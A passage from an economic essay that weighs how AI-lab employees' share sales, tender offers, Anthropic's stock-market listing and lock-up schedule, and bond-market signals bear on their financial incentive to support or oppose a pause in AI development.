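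The risk of extinction alone would have a much smaller effect. The employee puts that risk at 10 per cent over ten years, or about 1 per cent a year, so if every investor agreed with her, it would add only about one percentage point to the rate.

Real rates have been far below 31 per cent. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

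Growth and interest rates are linked, but only loosely. In the data that Chow and colleagues collected, when forecasters raised their expectations of long-term consumption growth by one percentage point over five years, real rates on inflation-linked bonds rose by about 0.6 points. Changes in expected growth explained only about a tenth of the changes in rates.

Low rates might also be compatible with an expectation of powerful AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues themselves point out that new products could keep extra money valuable however rich people became, and that uncertainty lowers rates because frightened people save. Someone who expects either a boom or the loss of her job may save more than someone who expects little change.

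Andrews and Farboodi studied how bonds reacted on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger, yields on long-term US government bonds should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Nearly all the movement came around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

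In the simplest model, a fall of this size means the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. It could instead mean investors lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and a world so rich that an extra dollar is worth nothing, because both affect bond prices in the same way.

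Good news about AI would be an odd reason for investors to expect less growth, and there are other explanations. AI may shift wealth from people who buy bonds to people who own shares, or enrich people who save most of what they earn. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question the pessimistic reading. Other work by Kung suggests that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer.

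The result may also be fragile. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once, it was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release but not within 30. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields moved in the opposite direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify, so the combined effect of all AI releases may be smaller.

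Bond markets seem to react to AI, but the reaction gives little sign that investors fear extinction more with each new model. Investors could still see a steady extinction risk of around 1 per cent a year, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates.

### A bet nobody can collect

Under the weighted rule, AI shares could look expensive even if traders feared extinction. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes in which investors still value money. Suppose investors raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1 to 50 per cent but kept the same views of every outcome in which people survive. An AI share and a bond paying on the same date would fall by the same proportion, so the share would look as expensive as before relative to the bond.

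Betting against AI companies would not help a trader who feared extinction. She could sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If humanity goes extinct, she won't be alive to collect. If it survives, her fear of extinction gave her no reason to expect the price to fall. She would profit from that fear only if investors panicked early enough for her to buy back the shares and spend the money.

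A bet on the end of the world therefore has to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, published such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

In effect, Yudkowsky took out a 13-year loan at about 5.5 per cent above inflation. If he values a dollar now and a dollar in 2030 equally, he gains only if he spends the $100 and thinks the world has less than an even chance of surviving until then. If he discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, the threshold rises to about 65 per cent. But an ordinary loan at 4 per cent above inflation would have been a better deal, since he wouldn't have to repay that if the world ended either. The real interest rate is already the market's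 price for this kind of bet, which is why Chow and colleagues look there for signs that investors fear extinction. With only $100 at stake, the bet is better evidence that both men wanted to make their views public than of the exact probabilities they had in mind.

Pessimists can't make such bets on a scale that would move markets. Banks lend against income and collateral, and few would lend millions for 13 years to someone who expected never to repay it. Even someone who doesn't need to borrow would change her spending only a little. With logarithmic utility and no wages, a person should spend a fraction of her wealth each year equal to her impatience plus her annual risk of death. If each is 1 per cent, as in Jones's calculations, the employee should spend $240,000 of her $12 million this year. Adding a 1 per cent risk of extinction raises this to $360,000, so she would sell an extra $120,000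 of shares a year, about 1 per cent of her stake.

She is in a better position than Yudkowsky, because if she sells shares to an investor who expects the world to carry on, she gets money now and never has to repay it. Moving that money into bonds would protect her if her company failed, but not against extinction, which would make the bonds worthless too. Selling makes sense as a response to extinction risk only if she uses the money while she is alive.

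## Selling before the outcome is known, through tender offers and a stock-market listing

Selling shares transfers the risk of the company's failure to the buyer, so an employee's exposure depends on how much she owns and when she can sell. Staff at a private company have few chances to sell because their shares don't trade on an exchange and the company can usually block a private sale, so most wait for a tender offer. After a listing, they can sell on the open market, but a lock-up limits how much they can sell in the first months.

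### How a tender offer works

*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes a share sale that OpenAI held in December 2024. The Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares at $210 each, a price that matched OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in a funding round two months earlier. OpenAI limited the sale to about 400 current and former employees who held RSUs granted more than two years before. Each could sell at most $10 million of vested shares, and they had until 24 December to decide whether to sell and how much.

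Together they held $2 billion of eligible shares, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If too many people wanted to sell, current staff would get priority, and OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million each.

Sometimes the company itself buys the shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes Anthropic's 2025 offer to buy back shares at its latest valuation at the time, $61.5 billion. Anyone with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million.

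Because the company sets these rules, staff who hope to sell have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In sales before 2024, OpenAI penalised former employees who had joined competitors, then changed the policy after criticism. An employee who wanted to campaign publicly for a pause might reasonably have worried that doing so would affect her chance to sell in the next round. Once a company is listed on the stock market, it has much less power to choose who sells.

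### What staff have sold so far

| Date | Company | Who could sell | Limit per person | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Holders of RSUs more than two years old | $10 million | Up to $1.6 billion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Staff with two years' service | 20% of shares, up to $2 million | Several hundred million dollars |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Holders of shares for two years | $30 million | $6.6 billion |
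| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Staff with one year's service | Not reported | Less than the $5–6 billion that buyers had ready |

The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* adds that OpenAI raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked it to. About 75 people sold the full $30 million, for a total of about $2.25 billion, a third of the sale. More than 500 others sold roughly $8 million each on average. Presumably some of them wanted to keep shares, and others had no more that they had held long enough to sell.

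In February 2026, the Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation* reported that Anthropic was lining up investors to buy staff shares at the valuation under discussion in its funding round. The size of the sale would depend on how many shares staff chose to sell. People Matters, a trade publication for human-resources managers, cited a Bloomberg report that the investors had between $5 billion and $6 billion ready.

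Staff offered less than the investors wanted to buy, according to Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Augment gains if people believe that company-run sales are underpriced, but a rough check supports its account. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that. This leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic's staff and the early investors in both companies, and Anthropic had already bought back several hundred million dollars of shares in 2025. If the estimate is right, staff sold less in Anthropic's 2026 sale than the investors were ready to buy.

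OpenAI was planning another sale when The Information made its estimate, and in August 2026 it reportedly bought back about $7 billion of shares.

### What Anthropic's listing allows

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 allowed much larger sales. Non-founder directors and current and former staff could sell up to about 315 million shares on the first day, worth $26 billion at the $83 offer price. That maximum is nearly twice what staff and early investors at both companies had sold privately in five years.

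They could sell so much only because Anthropic's lock-up has many exceptions. A lock-up normally stops insiders from selling straight after a listing, when heavy selling could sharply lower the price. It usually lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic holds most existing shareholders to that limit but releases some of their shares earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the stages of this release, and the German-language article *Anthropic Aktie* gives the calendar dates.

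| Date | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% of the shares of non-founder staff |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Four releases, up to 1.3 billion shares in total |
| After the 2026 results, early in 2027 | Up to 1.7 billion shares, including another 35% of staff holdings |
| After the first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | Up to 3 billion shares, including 29% of the founders' holdings |
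| After the third-quarter results, or November 2027 at the latest | The rest of the founders' and largest investors' shares |

The sources disagree about whether staff can sell in the December-to-February releases. Financial Express says they can. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the releases as being for small investors, and Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* lists only two early chances for staff to sell, on the first day and after the annual results.

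After those two chances, staff face an unusually strict rule. Most employees of listed companies can sell at any time during the trading window that follows each quarter's results, as Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains. Anthropic's staff must instead use a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only during a five-day window around the quarterly results, and many of them must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Other companies generally require these plans only for executives and senior managers.

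The example employee, with $10 million of shares, could sell $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the annual results, perhaps in February 2027. If she set up a plan for the remaining $5.5 million when the first-quarter results came out in early May, she could start selling them in early July. Turning all her vested shares into cash would take her almost eight months.

The price may also fall just when she can sell, because thousands of colleagues can sell then too. Michael Kramer, a market strategist quoted by Financial Express, pointed to the chip maker Cerebras, whose shares fell in September 2026 as its lock-up restrictions on selling ended. Tech Brew notes that many employees in the dot-com boom had to wait to sell after their companies listed, and lost much of their paper wealth when the bubble burst.

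The founders face the longest wait, although they could sell a little in the offering. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reported that each of the seven planned to sell slightly more than 3.3 million shares. Amodei sold 3.4 million, about 1.4 per cent of his shares, for about $280 million.

### The risk a holder bears before she sells

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an outcome that wipes out the shares, such as the company's ruin or human extinction. The chance that the shares survive for t years is 0.95 multiplied by itself t times, so

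chance of losing everything before selling = 1 − 0.95^t

The table applies this to a $10 million stake and assumes that the price otherwise stays the same.

| When she sells | Chance the shares are wiped out first | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0% | $0 |
| In six months | 2.5% | $250,000 |
| In one year | 5% | $500,000 |
| In four years | 18.5% | $1.85 million |
| In ten years | 40% | $4 million |

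If the employee sold as soon as Anthropic's staged releases allowed, she would lose about $220,000 on average, or just over 2 per cent of her stake, compared with an average loss of 40 per cent from the same danger if she held for ten years.

A rate of 5 per cent a year is more pessimistic than the employee's own forecast of a 20 per cent chance that the shares become worthless. If that forecast covers ten years, it implies a risk of about 2.2 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent if she sells in six months.

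Holding can still be the better choice, because the shares may rise. If the shares have a 5 per cent chance of becoming worthless each year, a holder breaks even on average over ten years if they gain 67 per cent in the outcomes where they keep their value. In the employee's forecast they gain much more than that, so she would never sell if she cared only about the average.

But with logarithmic utility and cash that keeps its value, she should keep about $8.2 million in shares and sell $1.8 million. If the benefit she gets from extra money falls faster as she gets richer (γ = 2), she should keep only about $4 million. Neither figure allows for tax. An employee who shares this forecast and wants security should sell some of her stake, but selling everything would be too cautious.

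If she put the proceeds into a fund that tracks the US stock market, she would still have a small indirect stake in her employer and a larger one in the rest of the AI industry. The fund would hold shares in Amazon and Google, and *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 14 per cent.

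### How selling weakens the tie to long-run safety

Suppose the employee has sold all her shares by the end of 2027 and her company causes a ruinous accident in 2031. She might lose her job, but she keeps her $10 million. Whoever owns the shares by then bears the loss, perhaps a pension fund that never saw the results of a safety test. Selling moves the financial risk from people who can observe the danger and have a little influence over it to people who can't observe or influence it. Critics have made the same complaint about executives who sold their shares in banks that later failed.

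Limited liability had already weakened staff's financial stake in the outcome, but selling shares doesn't end that stake at once, because staff also hold unvested shares. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic expects to record $23.7 billion of costs for staff RSUs over an average of about 2.1 years. That period roughly indicates how far ahead existing grants make staff care about the share price. It is long enough to discourage an employee from hiding a fault that would surface within a year, but does much less to discourage a decision whose consequences would take a decade to appear.

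A company could strengthen the tie by making staff keep their shares longer, but staff would then have more to lose from a pause.

### Why a pause before the sale costs the most

A pause is likely to reduce the share price, at least at first, because the company will start selling its next model later than investors expected. The reduction in danger is worth more to shareholders the longer they hold their shares, so an employee who is about to sell bears the whole fall in price and gets very little of the benefit.

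Suppose a pause cuts the yearly chance of a wipe-out from 5 to 3 per cent. The last column below shows how much the pause could lower her eventual sale price before it left her worse off.

| When she sells | Wipe-out risk without a pause | Wipe-out risk with a pause | Fall in price that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In six months | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| In two years | 9.8% | 5.9% | 4% |
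| In ten years | 40% | 26% | 19% |

An employee who plans to sell in six months loses from any pause that takes more than about 1 per cent off the price, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day. Someone who plans to hold for ten years comes out ahead unless the pause leaves the shares almost a fifth cheaper by then. Two colleagues with the same stake and the same fears about AI could therefore disagree about a pause just because one of them needs to sell sooner, for example to buy a house. If buyers thought the pause made the company safer, they would pay more for the shares, which would offset some of the fall for both colleagues.

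A pause can't reduce what she received for shares she has already sold. If she has sold 45 per cent of her shares when a pause cuts the price by 30 per cent, she loses $1.65 million instead of the $3 million she would have lost by keeping them all. Early sales therefore weaken both the capital argument for opposing a pause and the catastrophe argument for supporting one, and the net effect depends on which was stronger to begin with. The catastrophe argument hardly applied to someone who always meant to sell within a year, so for that person selling mostly removes a reason to oppose a pause.

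This gives staff a financial reason to prefer a pause later rather than now, whatever they think about the danger. At Anthropic the reason is probably strongest between the listing and the summer of 2027, when staff can see every day what their shares are worth but can't yet sell most of them. Dina reports that on the morning of the listing, protesters outside called for a freeze on AI. If they had got one that day, staff would still have had at least 90 per cent of their shares to sell. OpenAI filed draft listing papers in June 2026, so its staff may soon be in the same position.

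Preset plans make it harder for staff to sell in response to a pause, even one they see coming. An engineer might learn that a model has failed its safety tests and that her company is about to halt training. Under an ordinary trading policy, she could not trade until the news was public, but she could then sell in the next window. Under Anthropic's policy, any new plan takes up to 60 days to start. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, told Business Insider that when you see a headline, you "cannot immediately go and change your stock sales plan". If the engineer's existing plan sets a minimum price and the pause pushes the shares below it, she sells nothing.

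The founders, who would have the most say over a pause, can sell at most 29 per cent of their holdings before the second half of 2027. Until then they would bear most of the loss from either a pause that lowers the share price or an accident that ruins the company. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, a unilateral pause in this period is unlikely anyway. A coordinated pause is harder to rule out, because governments would not time it around one company's lock-up dates.

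### What staff who declined to sell reveal

Anthropic staff who turned down a chance to sell shares in early 2026 could expect another within about a year. Their decision is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that they expected the company to avoid disaster, or that they doubted its warnings about existential risk.

An employee could refuse to sell and still hold a very gloomy view of AI. Augment dates the sale to April 2026, seven months before the listing. Someone who feared a 5 per cent yearly chance of a wipe-out would have put the risk over those seven months at about 3 per cent, so she would have gained by waiting if she expected the shares to rise by more than that. Even if she had put the yearly chance at 50 per cent, a 50 per cent rise would have compensated her. *Anthropic Aktie* gives a price of $25.91 for early 2026, adjusted for a later share split, and $83 at the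 listing. Shares worth $10 million at the earlier price were worth $32 million at the listing, and about $31 million when the price dipped to about $80 a few days later.

Expected gains are the best explanation for why so many staff held on. Augment argues that staff declined because they thought a listing would bring a higher price than the investors were offering, and later evidence supported that view. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 29 April that investors were making offers at more than double the company's existing valuation. Staff had seen the company's sales growing, so they may well have known that the price was low. Outsiders later held on too. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, found that almost nobody was willing to sell in July, when private trading implied a valuation of $1.2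 trillion. But some holders may have been willing to sell and unable to get the company's approval, which weakens this evidence.

Tax could also have persuaded some staff to wait, even some who were fairly worried about the shares losing their value. The US government taxes most gains from exercising an option as income, at up to 37 per cent, but taxes any later gain at no more than 20 per cent if the owner has held the shares for over a year. For an employee with a $10 million gain that would qualify for the lower rate in a year, selling today would leave $6.3 million after federal tax, and waiting would leave $8 million. On average, waiting would leave her with more unless she thought the shares had more than a 21 per cent chance of being worthless by then.

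It can't explain most of what happened at Anthropic, though. Tax can also be a reason to sell early. HR Reporter notes that staff at private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay it. Tax also didn't stop more than 600 people from selling at OpenAI. Some who reached the $30 million limit there reportedly put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. This earned them a tax deduction and avoided tax on the gain. Since they gave away shares they couldn't yet sell, they don't seem to be saving all their money for a future without wages.

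Loyalty is harder to test. Anthropic's staff may have felt that selling would show a lack of faith in the company, or they may have overrated its prospects because they already believed in it when they joined. Optimistic and loyal employees both keep their shares, so the sale alone doesn't show which motive they had. Outside investors offer a partial test. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported just after the listing that the company's venture-capital backers were holding on too, although several stood to make at least ten times their money. These firms don't owe Anthropic loyalty as staff might, which favours expected gains as the explanation. But the lock-up prevented most of them from selling much at the time, so holding on wasn't entirely their choice.

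Some staff who kept their shares may have been unable to sell them. Employees with less than a year's service could not take part in the April sale, and recent recruits paid in RSUs probably could not either, because Anthropic's RSUs could not vest before the listing. Others may already have had enough cash from the 2025 buyback to feel secure. With $2 million in the bank, the example employee could wait for a better price without worrying about her mortgage.

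The decision to hold shares is better evidence of what staff thought about a pause than of what they thought about catastrophe. Anyone who waited for the listing took the risk that a pause would come first. If an employee expected the price to double by November, or to halve if there was a pause, holding was the better bet on average as long as she put the chance of a pause below two in three. Staff who held need not have thought a pause was impossible, only that it was not too likely in the next few months. They also had more to lose from a pause than colleagues who had sold.

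The releases in 2027 will be a better test of the capital argument. Someone who was only waiting for a better price should sell much of her stake once she can. Someone who believes owning capital will decide her family's place in the world after AGI should still hold a large part of her stake in 2028, although she may have moved some of the money into other companies.

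## Working out whether a pause raises or lowers the value of a stake

The catastrophe argument is most likely to hold for an employee who keeps her shares for years, because a catastrophe could happen before she sells. A pause makes her shares more likely to pay something but reduces the payment if they do. Whether she comes out ahead depends on how much the pause raises that chance and how much it reduces the payment.

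### The break-even condition

Call the chance that the shares end worthless p, and their average payoff in the surviving outcomes S. Without a pause, the stake pays (1 − p) × S on average. Suppose a pause cuts p by an amount d and leaves the holder with a fraction k of the payoff in the surviving outcomes, so that k is 0.9 if she gets 90 per cent of what she would have had. The pause raises the average only if

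(1 − p + d) × k × S > (1 − p) × S

S is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

k > (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + d)

The largest fall in value she can tolerate is 1 minus that fraction, or d ÷ (1 − p + d).

| Chance the shares end worthless (p) | Cut from the pause (d) | Value she must keep (k) | Largest tolerable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5 points | 94.1% | 5.9% |
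| 50% | 20 points | 71.4% | 28.6% |

The example employee's illustrative forecast puts p at 20 per cent, as in the middle row. A pause that cuts this to 15 per cent raises the chance that her shares pay from 80 to 85 per cent, so she breaks even if the shares lose one-seventeenth of their value (about 6 per cent). Anthropic's shares fell by more than twice that between the opening and the close on their first day of trading.

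Because d can't be larger than p, the tolerable fall can't be larger than p. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent should not give up more than 10 per cent of her shares' value, even for a pause that removes the danger completely. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If that were the only way for the shares to fail, a pause that halved the danger would justify a fall of 5 per cent at the low end of his range and 14 per cent at the high end. A holder who considers only the money should therefore welcome a pause if she thinks the danger is great and the pause would remove much of it, or if she expects the pause to reduce the shares' value very little.

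The size of the stake doesn't matter here, because the condition compares one average with another, but her attitude to risk does. Suppose the five points come entirely from a lower chance that her company is ruined, which would leave her alive with only $2 million. Under logarithmic utility, she should then accept a fall of about 15 per cent instead of 5.9 per cent, because the pause mostly helps her when she would otherwise be poorest. If the five points instead come from a lower chance of extinction, that reason doesn't apply, and the pause benefits her by making her more likely to survive.

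### What her own survival is worth

Suppose a pause cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent and leaves her with 80 per cent of her payoff if she survives. Her shares would pay $21.75 million on average without the pause and 0.85 × 0.8 × $27.2 million, or about $18.5 million, with it. The pause therefore costs her roughly $3.3 million and raises her chance of survival by 5 percentage points, so it is worth it to her if she values her survival at more than $3.3 million ÷ 0.05, or about $65 million.

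This threshold rises in proportion to the stake.

| Stake today | Average cost of the pause | Survival must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $330,000 | $6.5 million |
| $10 million | $3.3 million | $65 million |
| $44 million, the average at Anthropic's listing | $14 million | $287 million |
| $20 billion, a founder's | $6.5 billion | $130 billion |

Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an average American's life implies about $10 million for forty more years, well short of $65 million. But people with $10 million don't live on an average income, and would pay more to stay alive. If the employee spends $400,000 a year, the same method gives about $130 million for forty years under logarithmic utility, and more than $1 billion if γ is 2. Both figures exceed $65 million, so she should want the pause.

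For the same reason, it would be wrong to conclude from the bottom row of the table that a pause is never worthwhile for a founder. A very rich person would lose a fifth of a fortune, most of which she could never spend on herself. Under logarithmic utility, and leaving out wages, the pause is worthwhile for the example employee if a year of life is worth more than about 3.3 years of consumption. For someone with an unlimited stake, that threshold rises only to 3.8. Jones's average American values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, and richer people value it even more. The calculation is different for someone who plans to give the money away, since each dollar lost is a dollar less for the charity.

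The conclusion is much more sensitive to how much the pause reduces the risk of extinction. If it cut that risk by one percentage point instead of five, a year of life would have to be worth almost 16 years of consumption for the pause to be worthwhile. That is about twice what logarithmic utility implies for someone who spends $400,000 a year, who would break even at a cut of about two points. Nobody can measure the effect of a pause on extinction risk to within two points, so two careful people with the same stake could easily disagree about whether a pause would benefit them.

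A pause might also delay medical advances that would save her life. In Jones's example, AI halves an ordinary death rate of 1 per cent a year, so a one-year delay would lower her chance of survival by about half a percentage point. That loss is serious compared with a one-point cut in extinction risk, but small compared with a five-point cut.

Fear of death may well persuade a shareholder to accept a pause, but her shares are still a reason to hesitate.

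### What a company loses by pausing alone

Everything above takes k as given, but a pause can lower k simply by delaying the company. In the employee's forecast, shares that pay grow by about 10.5 per cent a year, so a company that reached every stage a year late, but was otherwise unaffected, would be worth 9.5 per cent less at the end of the ten years. To make up for that, the pause would have to cut her 20 per cent risk by more than eight percentage points. If she is happy to wait an eleventh year for the same money, she would lose much less from the delay.

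A company that pauses alone would also quickly lose ground to its rivals. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Six months into a unilateral pause, Anthropic would have no models less than six months old, and customers could probably get something as good for far less.

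Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. At that rate, the price falls by about 85 per cent in a year. A company that sold the same model throughout a one-year pause would need to sell nearly seven times as much by the end to earn the same revenue.

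Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing as it has. But that spending is divided among all sellers, and customers pay a premium for the best model, which a company gives up when it lets others overtake it. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

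Staff would leave too. If the share price dropped by half, so would an employee's future pay from her unvested shares, and a rival that was still growing could offer her a new grant at its own share price. Those who most wanted to keep building would be the most likely to leave, and they would take what they knew with them. This lowers k, because the company loses its best researchers, and d, because a less scrupulous competitor gains them. A company that seriously expected to pause could pay more in cash or buy back shares in advance, so that fewer staff lost money when it happened.

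### The computing bill during a pause

A pause would leave Anthropic with much of the bill for the computing power it has already ordered. Its prospectus amendment of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. If a pause stopped its growth, the computing bill alone would use up all its revenue.

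Other counts of the same commitments are much lower. TechCentral.ie puts the firm commitments Anthropic has made since late 2025 to rent chips and servers at $417 billion or more, and says the total could nearly double if planned or cancelable contracts are included. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion over the next decade, most of it noncancelable. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds possible payments of $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic leaves out of its total. Only the firm commitments matter in a pause, because a company that has stopped training can drop the rest, and they seem to be around half of the headline figure.

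Anthropic's contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, run into 2029 and could cost up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times. During a year-long unilateral pause, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $37 billion of that, while SpaceXAI would be free to keep training Grok.

Yet the computing bill adds less to k than you might expect from its size. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 6.4 per cent of the company's $1.1 trillion value at the offer price. If every chip it pays for stood idle that year, the waste would be 6.4 per cent of the shares' value, slightly too much for a pause to benefit a holder in the middle row of the first table. But some chips would stay in use, because Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers. The company could also survive the year, since it had more than $200 billion in cash after the listing, enough for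 about three years of payments at that rate.

The bill becomes dangerous if customers leave at the same time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much people use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell because revenue grew more than thirteenfold in a year while computing costs quadrupled. A pause would stop the revenue growth, but computing costs would largely keep growing as deliveries that Anthropic has already ordered arrive.

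A unilateral pause could therefore make d negative. It would lower the chance that Anthropic's own model causes a disaster but raise the chance that the company goes bankrupt, and a share is worthless in either case. If a company has fixed bills, a long enough pause could make its shares riskier even while reducing the danger to the world.

### What changes if everyone pauses

In a coordinated pause, customers have nowhere better to go and staff have no faster-moving rival to join. The leading companies also no longer have to outspend one another. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, a fall that *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes to computing power rented at short notice. A company that could do without such rentals, because none of its competitors was training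 a bigger model either, might well make more money during a pause than before it.

A coordinated pause also removes more danger than a unilateral one. Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the employee's 10 per cent extinction risk, and a pause halves the danger from each developer that takes part. The risk then falls by one percentage point if her company pauses alone and by five if all five pause. The table combines these figures with guesses for k of 0.6 for the unilateral pause and 0.9 for the coordinated one. It leaves out any change in her company's risk of ruin.

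| | No pause | Her company alone | All five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance her shares end worthless | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| Average payoff if they pay | $27.2 million | $16.3 million | $24.5 million |
| Expected payoff | $21.75 million | $13.2 million | $20.8 million |
| Value of k needed to break even | | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Her survival must be worth more than | | $854 million | $19 million |

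The coordinated pause costs her less than $1 million on average, and if k were 0.95 it would make her slightly richer. The unilateral pause costs her $8.5 million and adds only a fifth as much safety. Someone can therefore consistently support a coordinated pause and oppose a unilateral one, even if she cares only about her shares and her own life.

The main objection to this table is that it holds rivals' behavior fixed. If a leading company stopped, others might follow, or governments might act. If a unilateral pause had a one-in-five chance of turning into a coordinated one, the survival threshold would fall from $854 million to about $390 million, which is still a lot to ask of someone with a $10 million stake. The case for going first therefore depends on a good chance that others will follow. Axios reports that signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" said competitive pressure left no company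 able to slow down alone.

A coordinated pause is less certain to protect the leaders, because its effect depends on what the rule forbids. The leaders keep their advantage if the rule freezes every developer where it stands, but if it sets a ceiling on capability, developers below the ceiling can keep improving until they reach it. That would take them about four months, if Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is right, and several companies would then be selling much the same thing. Anthropic told investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow" anyway. Under a ceiling it would narrow quickly, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models.

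A rule that bound only American companies would have a similar effect. Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechCentral.ie says costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. For an Anthropic shareholder, a pause that left Moonshot free to continue would be closer to a unilateral one, so k would be lower than 0.9.

The computing contracts would also remain a problem. If all the leading developers wanted less computing power at once, none of them could easily rent its spare chips to another. Suppliers might agree to postpone payments, especially those that own shares in their customers. But Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, so it would recover only about 14 cents through its shares for every dollar of Anthropic's bill it forgave. It would have good reason to be generous only if it thought Anthropic would otherwise default. The International Monetary Fund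 has warned about these interlinked investments. TechCentral.ie explains that they could cause falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and missing revenue to arrive together.

A coordinated pause may also reduce the value of the employee's other savings. Axios estimates that around 40 per cent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. If she has sold some of her shares and put the money in an index fund, a pause that hit chip makers and data-centre owners would reduce the value of that investment, whereas a unilateral pause at her company might raise it.

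### Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it went

Anthropic once promised to stop development, even if it had to do so alone, if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

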